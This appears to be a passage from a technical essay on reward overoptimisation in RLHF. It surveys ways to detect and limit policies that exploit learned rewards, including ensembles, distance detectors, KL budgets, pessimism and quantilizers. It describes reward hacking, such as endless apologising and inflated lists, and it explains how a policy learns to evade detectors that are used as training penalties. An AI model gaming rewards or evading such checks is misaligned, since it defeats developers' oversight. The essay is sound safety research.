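Toxicologists have an advantage that developers of learned rewards usually lack, because they know that for most pollutants a lower dose is safer and zero is safest. Overestimating the harm may impose unnecessary costs, but it doesn't expose anyone to a more dangerous dose. A regulator who is unsure can therefore take the lower bound on the benchmark dose and divide it by ten, knowing that both steps make the limit safer. A trial team that is unsure about a dose can return to the next lower one.

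Behaviour has no equivalent of a lower dose, because an answer can be too brief or too detailed, and too cautious or too confident. Dividing every learned reward by ten would not change which response scores highest. A developer can give lower scores to unfamiliar behaviour, but the cautious bound in Breakout did this and rejected the best player. Keeping the starting policy can also do harm, since it may give bad advice or fail at its task.

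Toxicologists face the same difficulty with nutrients, where both too little and too much cause harm. Zero exposure is therefore not a safe fallback, and a cautious lower bound may fall below what the body needs. EFSA says such cases need special modelling, and that it needs more experience with them before it can develop guidance.

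## How can one tell that a policy has left the region where its reward is reliable?

A developer cannot try a behaviour at a lower dose, as one can with a drug, and so needs some warning that a learned reward's scores have stopped tracking quality. One check uses only the original data and can be run before any optimisation. The others examine the policy's outputs as training changes them.

### Holding out the best examples

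The most direct check is to test the extrapolation on examples whose quality is already known. The developer sorts the examples by quality, fits the reward on the worse ones and tests it on the better ones. Brown and colleagues made similar extrapolation plots for Atari games, but those plots required recordings better than any demonstration. This check instead holds out the best of the developer's own examples.

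In the example of answers with varying detail, the five demonstrations at x = 1 to 5 earn 13, 24, 33, 40 and 45. The table shows two ways of holding out two of them and fitting a line to the other three.

| Fitted on | Held out | Line | Predictions | True rewards | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, 3, 5 | x = 2, 4 | 6.3 + 8x | 22.3, 38.3 | 24, 40 | −1.7, −1.7 |
| x = 1, 2, 3 | x = 4, 5 | 3.3 + 10x | 43.3, 53.3 | 40, 45 | +3.3, +8.3 |

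The first split, which a random draw could easily produce, suggests that the line is accurate and slightly pessimistic. The second shows an overestimate that more than doubles in one step. Both lines rank their held-out answers correctly, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem. The developer also has to check calibration, which is whether the predicted differences are the right size.

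A reward can be calibrated even when the data are comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if one answer scores 3 points higher than another, people should choose it 95% of the time. If they choose it only 75% of the time among the held-out answers, the real difference is log 3, or about 1.1, and the reward differences between good answers are almost three times too large.

A random test set can't replace this check because it contains too few of the comparisons that will matter. *Chasing the Tail* gives a formula for the effect of errors at each level of quality. Suppose the learned reward spreads the starting policy's responses evenly between 0 and 1, and training uses a penalty strength τ of 0.1. The trained policy then draws about 63% of its responses from the top tenth by learned score and fewer than one in 10,000 from the bottom tenth, even though its KL divergence from the starting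 policy is only 1.3 nats.

In a random test set, both responses come from the top tenth in just 1% of pairs, so a reward that ranked those pairs at random would lose half a percentage point of accuracy. After training, such pairs make up 40% of the total. The same analysis finds that a reward that ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly, and misgrades the rest, still comes close to the optimum at moderate KL divergence.

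The check needs several responses to each prompt, because comparing answers to different questions is not very informative. It also needs two independent sets of judgements, one to select the best examples and another to grade them. If the same noisy judgements do both, some examples will be in the top group because a judge was generous. Their recorded quality will then be too high, which can hide an overestimate by the reward.

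Passing the check still doesn't show that the reward is reliable beyond the best example, because the held-out answers also come from people who were trying to write well, whereas an optimiser searches for whatever scores well. Nobody appears to have published this test for a language reward model, which is surprising given how few resources it needs. The case for it therefore rests on theory and on the Atari plots.

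### Distance inside the reward model

Once a policy exists, a developer can measure how far its outputs lie from the data used to fit the reward. Ecologists' dissimilarity index could do this, although it is not an established method for language. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a learned reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's internal representation of a prompt and response. Those numbers can replace temperature and rainfall in the index, and the size of each weight, rescaled for the standardised numbers, can replace variable importance. The rest of the calculation follows Meyer and Pebesma. All responses to one prompt must be in the same fold, or near-copies will make the data look denser than they are.

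Suppose the average distance between training responses is 20, and 95% of them have a neighbour within 12 in another fold. The cut-off is then 12/20, or 0.6. A policy output 9 away from its nearest training response has an index of 9/20, or 0.45, and is inside the cut-off, while one 15 away has an index of 0.75 and is outside. About 5% of ordinary responses will also be outside, so the useful figure is the share of outputs outside at each stage of training. A rise from 5% to 30% would be a clear sign that the policy has moved away from the training responses.

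The closest published methods come from work on *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a reward model that predicts preferences from a compressed summary of each response. It is trained with a technique called an information bottleneck, which favours summaries that help predict which response people prefer and penalises any other information about the response.

Their detector, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the trained policy's outputs into clusters within this compressed space. It measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest output of the starting policy, multiplies that distance by the number of outputs in the cluster, and adds up the results. If 100 outputs form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 10. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 6, the index rises to 9 + 60, or 69.

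When the researchers trained a policy on an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, as a group of outliers appeared. GPT-4 classified most of the outliers as overoptimised. These were the most favourable conditions for any such test, because the policy was not training on InfoRM and so training did not reward it for evading the detector.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) replaced the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance that ExDet uses. If the starting policy's outputs have a normal distribution in the compressed space, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that a new output would lie that far out by chance. The method flags outputs with a probability below 0.01 and reports the share flagged. The researchers call this share MOP, but it is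 unrelated to the ecologists' MOP. Across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were consistently much further out than normal responses.

This is good evidence that gross failures can be detected, but GPT-4 was looking for known faults such as excessive caution and repetitive text, so the results provide little evidence about subtler ones. The distances are also measured from the starting policy's outputs, not from the reward's training data, so they won't show whether the starting policy already writes answers unlike those the reward was fitted on. Miao and colleagues found no such pattern in reward models without the bottleneck, so a developer can't simply apply the test to an existing reward.

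*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to reward apologies, and a policy that kept apologising until training collapsed. In groups of eight hacked and eight normal responses, internal representations were less similar between the two kinds than within each kind. But a detector built on that contrast needs examples of the hack, which a developer won't have the first time the hack appears.

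The number of dimensions may partly explain why compression matters. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and a response is ordinary apart from a score far above average. With two features, the 0.01 rule flags the response once its score is about 2.9 standard deviations above average. With 64 features the threshold is about 5.5, and with 4,096, the size of the representation in several common models, it is about 15. Ordinary variation in the thousands of other directions masks the change in the score, which is the quantity being optimised. Real features are correlated, so the true figures would be less extreme.

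Developers also can't use distance to tell a new mistake from a new achievement, such as the excellent Breakout player's. An alarm means that the data no longer support the score, and the developer then needs a judge to evaluate the outputs.

### When several reward models disagree

A different approach is to fit several reward models to the same data and see where their scores diverge. The models should agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. Cautious training lowers the reward where they disagree. The table shows three rules for combining five scores, applied to invented examples.

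| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad answer that some models overrate | 4, 3, 2, 0, −1 | 1.6 | −1 | −0.12 |
| Bad answer that all models overrate | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Ranking by the mean puts both bad answers above the good one. The two cautious rules reject the first bad answer but rank the second one highest, because the models give it similar scores.

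Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules approximate a single formula:

r̃ = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

- r̃ is the cautious reward used for training.
- r is the score, which varies across the models.
- E[·] is the average over the models.
- τ is the strength of the KL penalty.

When τ is very large, the formula gives the mean, and as τ approaches zero it gives the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. For the second response in the table, with τ = 1, it gives 0.24. The appropriate degree of caution therefore depends on how hard the policy will be optimised, and a weaker KL penalty requires a larger deduction from the mean.

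Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules using Gao and colleagues' design and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. In one version, they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate human disagreement. They fitted five small reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, that differed only in their random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

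With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score never declined under either cautious rule, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone only reduced the decline. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. Ensembles of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

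Disagreement among the five scores also worked as a detector of unreliable reward. When the policy trained on their mean, their variance nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold, from a higher starting point, with noisy labels.

Results with human preferences are less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then made five reward models from each, for a total of 25 per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made their rankings diverge further, especially when the KL penalty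 was weak.

Reward models that shared their pretraining gave more similar scores, including to responses that separately pretrained models scored lower, so they made a worse ensemble. With the largest reward models and best-of-n, responses chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. But pretraining several large models just to get a better warning would be very expensive.

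Comparisons determine only differences in score, so each model can shift all its scores for a given prompt by its own constant. The lowest of five scores is then meaningless, because it may come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

Even the more varied ensembles failed when all the models made the same mistake. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. All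 the models in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so checking for disagreement between them did not reveal the problem.

Eisenstein and colleagues think this happens because ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the data, where every model may extrapolate in the same way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges on the one that the models' average reward favours. This is the right policy if the models' errors cancel out, but if they share a bias, adding more models only reproduces that bias more precisely.

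Much of the difference between the two studies is probably because Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model with random mistakes added, while human preferences contain systematic tendencies that every reward model can learn and exaggerate. I would therefore treat disagreement among reward models as evidence of a problem, but agreement as only weak evidence of safety.

Newer methods mostly try to estimate uncertainty with less computation or better calibration. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and got gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the model's errors on held-out data, and gives uncertain scores less influence in training. It reports better calibration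 and less reward hacking on three preference datasets. The usual guarantee for conformal intervals requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones, but optimisation makes them less alike. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several designs and finds that the uncertainty estimates need to be evaluated as well as the reward's accuracy.

Distance from the reward models' training data and disagreement among the reward models can also give conflicting results. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy with DPO at three levels of caution, then optimised each version against three reward models. The most cautious version wrote responses closest to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed about them most. The paper also reports the most reward hacking in that version. The evidence is weak because three results fall in a given order by chance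 one time in six, and because the paper describes a mostly negative gap between learned and true reward as overestimation, although its own definition implies underestimation. Still, it is a useful warning against treating the two measures as interchangeable.

### Checking the policy as it trains

None of these measures shows directly whether the outputs are getting better, so a developer also needs fresh judgements. The developer can pause training every few hundred steps, collect answers to the same prompts from the current policy and an earlier version, and ask judges who can't see the scores which answers they prefer.

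Small declines take many comparisons to detect. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5 percentage points, so a policy that now wins 48% of the time can't be distinguished from one that still wins 50%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 2,500 comparisons. A developer who collects only a few hundred will notice a collapse but not a slow decline.

The judge also has to be independent of the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with two models, one fitted to the same preference data as the rewards and another, PaLM 2, that was not. PaLM 2's evaluations revealed more reward hacking, probably because the other judge had learned some of the same errors as the rewards.

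A developer can track simple statistics, such as length, the share of answers that are lists, or the amount of copied text, and compare them with those of the preferred responses in the data. These statistics take much less effort to collect than judgements. The rise in lists from 8% to about 50% would have been obvious long before training ended, and nothing in the data justified it. This works only for features that someone thinks to count, and Eisenstein and colleagues found theirs by examining the outputs by hand. A change can also be an improvement, since some questions need longer answers, so a developer who sees drift still has to read the outputs to judge whether the policy has failed.

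Judgements of the current policy's outputs can also be used to measure how accurate the reward is on the outputs it scores during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that standard benchmarks use different prompts and responses from other models, so their accuracy figures may be misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested this by training policies on different reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, correlated negatively with the results, and accuracy on the training prompts was a much better guide to which reward would produce the best policy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that many reward models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the problems changes.

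Accuracy on the policy's own outputs is still an average, and it can hide a dangerous tail. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies questions with right and wrong answers whose scores are normally distributed. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

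n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

- n* is the number of draws at which they meet.
- μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers.
- σ_c and σ_w are the standard deviations of those scores.

Suppose rewards for correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and rewards for wrong answers average 0. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, the reward ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 73% of the time, and n* is about 260. Raising that standard deviation to 1.5 lowers the ranking accuracy only to 71%, but it lowers n* to about 7. The formula is rough, particularly for small n, but it shows why a developer should compare the highest scores of good and bad outputs as well as their averages.

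### When the detector becomes a target

The ecologists' cut-off assumes that nobody chose the places on the map for their prediction errors. It is meant to ensure only that the average error inside the area of applicability is as expected, so an optimiser can still find large errors there, very close to the data. The robot that opened the wrong drawer is an example, because its starting policy already made that mistake.

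Using a detector as a penalty makes the problem worse, because training then favors errors that the detector misses. In the earlier example of a representation with 4,096 independent features, an ordinary response has a Mahalanobis distance of about 64. A response that is five standard deviations above average on one feature and otherwise ordinary has a distance of about 64.2, so a penalty proportional to distance would barely affect it. With only two features, the same deviation would raise the distance from about 1.4 to 5.1, and the penalty would more than triple.

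Such penalties can still help. In their 2025 work, Miao and colleagues subtracted the Mahalanobis distance from InfoRM's score during training. With Llama 2 as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, training with the penalty beat training without it on 39.2% of harmlessness prompts and lost on 16.3%, with ties on the rest. On helpfulness prompts the difference was much smaller, 28.2% against 24.2%. Discounting uncertain rewards reduced hacking by 93.6% in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), but this was in small grid worlds, where a policy has far fewer ways to get round a penalty than it does in language.

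A detector no longer provides independent evidence once its output is used as a penalty in training. In Coste and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels, variance between the reward models rose by only about 20% during training when it was penalised, compared with 2.5-fold when it was not. The low variance could mean that the policy stayed where the reward models were right, or that it moved to where they made the same errors. The gold score showed that the policy had mostly improved, but a developer has no gold score and cannot distinguish the two cases by the variance alone. Tien and colleagues' robots are an example of the second case, since they exploited the network that was meant to keep them near the data.

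A developer can avoid training a policy to evade every detector by keeping at least one out of training, preferably one that uses different data and a different model. Using that detector only to decide when to stop selects for evasion much less strongly than using it as a penalty, but still does so to some degree. If a team tries 20 settings and keeps the one that triggers the fewest alarms, it has also selected for policies that the detector fails to catch. The final check therefore has to use new judgements that played no part in choosing the policy, and it should cover both a random sample of outputs and those that the learned reward scores highest.

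## What limits keep optimisation within the region the data support?

A detector shows that a policy has left the region the data support only after training has gone too far. Developers can also limit the optimisation in advance, most often with a KL penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that the penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting policy and exploiting weaknesses in the reward. Stopping training early has much the same effect. Neither method determines how far the policy should be allowed to move, which ought to depend on how much data was used to learn the reward.

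### A divergence budget that grows with the data

Aouad and colleagues worked out this dependence in a deliberately simple model. It has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution. Each prompt makes a random fraction of the pool suitable as answers. The comparisons cover pairs that someone chose without knowing their rewards. However cleverly a policy uses those comparisons, its average gain over the starting policy is limited:

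gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

- σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards.
- K is the KL budget in nats.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the fraction of the pool that suits a given prompt.

The proof has one part for the budget and one for the data. For the budget, a standard inequality for KL divergence shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises this bound, giving σ√(2K). For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the mean and choosing it gains nothing. The gain therefore can't exceed the best compared response's lead over the mean, which for N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N).

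If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), the gain can be at most 5.16σ with 300,000 comparisons and only 5.59σ with ten times as many. The ceilings set by the budget and the data are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM). For 300,000 comparisons, that is 13.3 nats if p = 1 and 6.4 nats if p = 0.001. Ten times the data justifies only 2.3 nats more. Because nobody knows p for a real dataset, the formula is more useful for deciding how much to increase a budget as the data grow than for setting its size.

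The meeting point isn't the peak of the true reward either. The proof that such gains are achievable uses an ideal learned reward, equal to the average true reward given the data. Optimising that reward harder never lowers the true reward on average, but this isn't guaranteed for real learned rewards.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and learned rewards with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used 300 comparisons per prompt and increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each learned reward, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. A straight line in √log M accounted for 97–99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels, and about 95–96% when random choice reversed about a third of the labels.

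This is good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with more data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest model, log M fitted about as well as √log M, and slightly better when labels were noisy. The researchers also used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer couldn't do. They left human labels and actual policy training to future work.

The theory also doesn't allow for extrapolation. Because rewards in the model are independent, comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Yet the learned rewards improved the choice among the test responses, none of which had been in a comparison because all the test prompts were new. The rewards must have relied on features that good responses share. The theory represents all such generalisation by the single number p, so it can't show when a shared feature stops being a reliable sign of a good response.

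### How little a KL budget guarantees

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) give a formula that connects a policy's divergence to the errors of its reward:

average error under the trained policy ≤ (KL + log E₀[exp(λh)]) / λ

- h is the size of the learned reward's error on a response.
- E₀[·] is an average over the starting policy's responses.
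- λ is any positive number, and the best choice gives the tightest limit.

Suppose the learned reward is wrong by 10 on 1% of the starting policy's responses and correct on the rest. The average error is then 0.1. A KL budget of 1 nat lets the policy give the misjudged responses 36% of the time, which raises the average error to about 3.6. A budget of 0.1 nats still lets the average error reach 0.8. If the errors have a heavy tail, the exponential average is infinite and the formula gives no limit on the average error, as in the catastrophic case that Kwa and colleagues described.

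### Lowering the reward where data are thin

A KL budget treats all changes alike, whether or not the data support them. Pessimism instead lowers the reward of responses that the data cover poorly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this for a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The comparisons give a best guess for the weights and a region of other plausible weights around it. The method scores each policy by the lowest reward that any plausible weights would give it. For a single response, this is

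cautious reward = best guess − f × √((φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v))

- φ is the list of the response's features.
- v is a reference point, ideally the features of a very common response. The best guess is also relative to v.
- Σ records how much the compared responses differed from each other on each feature and combination of features.
- f sets the size of the region of plausible weights, and shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

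The expression under the root has the same form as leverage, but it measures coverage by the differences within compared pairs. So a feature that never differed within a pair gets a very large penalty, however often it appeared in the data.

Zhu and colleagues prove that more data can't always replace caution. In their example with four possible actions, a policy that trusts the best guess of the reward falls short by at least 0.1 in average reward, however many comparisons there are. The cautious policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. A plain fit can fail in this way when a poor answer hardly ever appears in a comparison. That answer may win its only comparison by luck, and thousands of comparisons among other answers won't correct its score.

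If the reward has the assumed form, the cautious policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy whose features the data cover well. This guarantee doesn't extend to behaviour beyond the data. In the example of answers with varying detail, the fitted line has a slope of 8. If the reference point is x = 3 and the data compare every pair of the five answers, Σ is 5 and the cautious reward is 8(x − 3) − f|x − 3|/√5. This rises without limit as x grows if f is below about 17.9, and has its maximum at x = 3, an average demonstration, if f is above that. No value of f makes the optimiser stop at the true peak of 7, because both the penalty and the prediction grow linearly.

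The formula can't be applied directly to neural networks. For these, Zhu and colleagues regard keeping the policy close to its starting point as a practical form of pessimism. This works only to the extent that the starting policy's responses resemble those in the comparisons.

### The price of caution

Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that guarding against the worst possible reward is too cautious. Their method instead guards against regret, which is how much less reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy would under the same reward function. Suppose two answers have learned rewards of 1 and 0, and the errors in these scores could add up to as much as 2. A policy that maximises its worst-case reward gives each answer half the time, because whichever answer it favoured could be the one whose score is too high. A policy that minimises its worst-case regret still hedges, but gives the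 higher-scoring answer 75% of the time.

They compared the two approaches by training a 0.5-billion-parameter language model and scoring it with a separate gold reward model. The table shows both rewards as gains over the starting policy, averaged over five runs. GRPO is a training algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
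|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Guarding against worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Guarding against worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

Guarding against the worst-case reward lost about a third of the gain that plain PPO achieved. The regret method did best, but the researchers used a stronger reward model to tune it and to set how large it assumes errors become as the policy moves away from its starting point. A developer without a trustworthy stronger model might get a smaller benefit. Developers would also still need to stop optimising before the policy drifts too far, because all the methods could deteriorate beyond that point.

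They also prove that if the learned reward ranks every response correctly, the regret method does at least as well as guarding against the worst-case reward. In that case, always choosing the top-ranked response would do better still. The theorem doesn't cover the difficult choice of how much to hedge when the ranking may be wrong.

### Limiting how much any response can gain

A third kind of limit caps the factor by which training or selection can increase a response's probability. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why best-of-n lacks such a limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on its shortfall from a good policy is

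C/n + ε√n

- C measures how much more probable the good policy makes its responses than the starting policy does.
- ε is the learned reward's typical error on the starting policy's responses.

More draws raise the chance of including a good response, which reduces the first term, but also the chance of including a badly overrated one, which increases the second. If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the bound is about 0.19 at n = 160, but by n = 10,000 it is back up to 1, where it guarantees nothing. The researchers also construct problems in which best-of-n gets worse at roughly this rate.

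Their alternative multiplies each response's starting probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ. β controls the degree of caution, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Suppose a mistake has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a score of 1, while everything else scores 0. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the KL-penalised policy makes this mistake 18% of the time. With β at 0.1, the linear rule raises its probability only 11-fold, to about 1 in 9,000. The drawback is that an equally rare brilliant response would get the same small increase.

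Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems with a small language model and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the starting policy. Best-of-n used 8,192 draws, and the cautious method used the best value of β.

| Reward model's parameters | Best-of-n | Cautious sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
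| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Caution prevented the harm from the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two largest. Across all the tasks, many differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-n was already close to the best possible here because every answer was either right or wrong. They expect a larger difference on tasks such as writing proofs, where the reasoning matters as well as the answer.

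Quantilizers, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, set a simpler limit. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of the starting policy's responses, as ranked by the learned reward, so no response can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the starting policy. If the starting policy causes a harm once in 100,000 responses, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes it at most once in 1,000, even if the learned reward gives the harmful response its highest score.

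The starting policy again produces each level of detail from 1 to 10 equally often, and we rank its answers with the straight line.

| Fraction q | Levels of detail produced | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 to 10 | 38.5 |
| 70% | 4 to 10 | 45.0 |
| 50% | 6 to 10 | 46.0 |
| 30% | 8 to 10 | 44.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 40.0 |

With q = 50%, the average is slightly above the best demonstration's 45, even though the line is badly wrong at the top. But choosing 50% requires knowing the true rewards, and a different curve would have a different best q. The guarantee also depends on the starting policy. If that policy often causes some harm, even doubling the frequency of that harm may be too much.

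Capping the reward leads to almost the same policy. If every score above 47, the line's prediction for the best demonstration, counts as 47, x = 10 scores the same as x = 5. Training with a very weak KL penalty then produces the levels from 5 to 10 equally often, with an average true reward of 45.8. Without the cap, it would produce only x = 10, which has a true reward of 40. But the cap discards the learned reward's information about which responses beyond the best demonstration are better, so any further improvement depends on what the starting policy already produces.

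A smooth function that flattens high scores, such as a sigmoid, preserves their order, so it doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. It does help in KL-penalised training, because limiting the size of a score limits how much probability one response can gain.

### Laboratory results from protein design

Protein engineers also search for designs that score higher on a fitted model, and they can measure the results in the laboratory. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) point out in *Is novelty predictable?* that the search has to go beyond the training data to find anything better, and that the model is least trustworthy there.

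One response is to train the model not to overestimate unfamiliar designs. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) does this near the training data, using designs that an optimiser found by increasing the model's predicted score. This corrects the errors most likely to mislead the search.

Fannjiang and Listgarten also discuss refitting the model at each step of the search, with more weight on training examples that resemble the current designs. This reduces the effective sample size, which is usually calculated as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 10 of 1,000 measured proteins resemble the current designs and get a weight of 100, while the rest get a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only about 39. Fannjiang and Listgarten consider knowledge from outside the data more promising for distant designs.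 A model based on physics, for example, should be about equally accurate everywhere, even if a fitted model is more accurate close to the data.

In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) tested how far such a search can go. They used GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies, and trained models on versions with only one or two mutations. Across 100 networks that differed only in their random starting values, predictions agreed within two mutations of the natural protein but diverged beyond that, reaching implausibly extreme values.

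They then used eight models to design proteins with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 mutations, chose 41 designs for each model and number of mutations, and had yeast cells produce them. The success rate was high at 5 and 10 mutations and fell sharply beyond that. Nearly all the 5- and 10-mutation designs from the two simplest models bound antibodies more strongly than the natural protein. In a closer test of designs picked from this screen, all five with 5 to 10 mutations bound more strongly than the natural protein, and all five with 20 mutations bound less strongly. *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data*, an earlier study of the same protein, had also found that a design with 10 mutations was soluble but designs with more mutations were not.

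So the models could go up to five times the number of mutations in their data and still produce better proteins than nature's. The structure of the problem helped them. Fannjiang and Listgarten cite evidence that the effects of single mutations dominate and that interactions between mutations are sparse. The simplest models combined individually beneficial mutations, so much of their success came from adding up effects already in the data. It is much less clear whether the qualities of a good essay add up in this way.

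Individual convolutional networks, which detect patterns along the sequence, produced fewer strong binders than the simple models did. Using the 5th percentile of 100 such networks' predictions, a pessimistic estimate, raised performance to the simple models' level, but so did using the median. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from combining many networks rather than from pessimism.

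The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with the check that holds out the best examples, because a model can pass a test of modest extrapolation and still fail when an optimiser chooses which designs to try. A network that uses the protein's structure was the best at finding the top versions among 121,174 with four mutations, which is already beyond its training data. It did worse than the simple models when designing proteins with five or more mutations.

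Even the successful designs show the effect of optimising a stand-in for affinity. They gave a stronger binding signal than the natural protein, but their affinity, measured by the concentration needed for binding, was not significantly different. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the training data partly reflected how slowly the protein releases the antibody, and that the models improved this rather than affinity.

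### New comparisons after every step

The limits described so far keep the learned reward fixed and restrict how far the policy is optimised against it. A developer can instead optimise the policy a little, have people compare the new policy's outputs, refit the reward with those comparisons, and repeat. The new comparisons provide data in part of the region where the reward previously had to extrapolate.

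Choosing each comparison based on earlier results can also find a better response with the same number of comparisons. In the simple model of Aouad and colleagues, 300,000 noise-free comparisons are enough to compare every pair among 774 responses and identify the best, which averages about 3.2σ above the mean. If the pairs aren't fixed in advance, the same number of comparisons can instead run a knockout tournament, in which only winners go on to the next comparison. This can find the best of 300,001 responses, which averages about 4.6σ above the mean. The practical advantage would be smaller because real judgements are noisy. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

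Zhu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the most informative pairs for learning the reward differ in ways that earlier comparisons covered poorly. If all the detailed answers so far were cautious and all the brief ones confident, nobody can tell whether people were judging detail or caution. Comparing two equally detailed answers, one cautious and one confident, would help to separate the two. A developer also needs comparisons among the current policy's highest-scoring outputs, because the next round of training will push the policy towards outputs like these.

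The best evidence for refitting in language models is still Ye and Benton's experiment, where regular retraining of the grader recovered the full improvement. The Breakout result, where two rankings corrected the cautious bound, also supports refitting. Both experiments were small, and neither shows for how many rounds refitting would keep working.

The procedure resembles dose escalation in drug trials. A developer can undo a bad step more easily than a trial team can, by restoring a saved copy of the previous policy. But a policy can change in thousands of ways at once, rather than just up or down like a dose, so a small step in KL divergence can still produce entirely new behaviour. A rare but serious fault may also not show up in a few hundred comparisons, just as a rare side effect may not show up in three patients.

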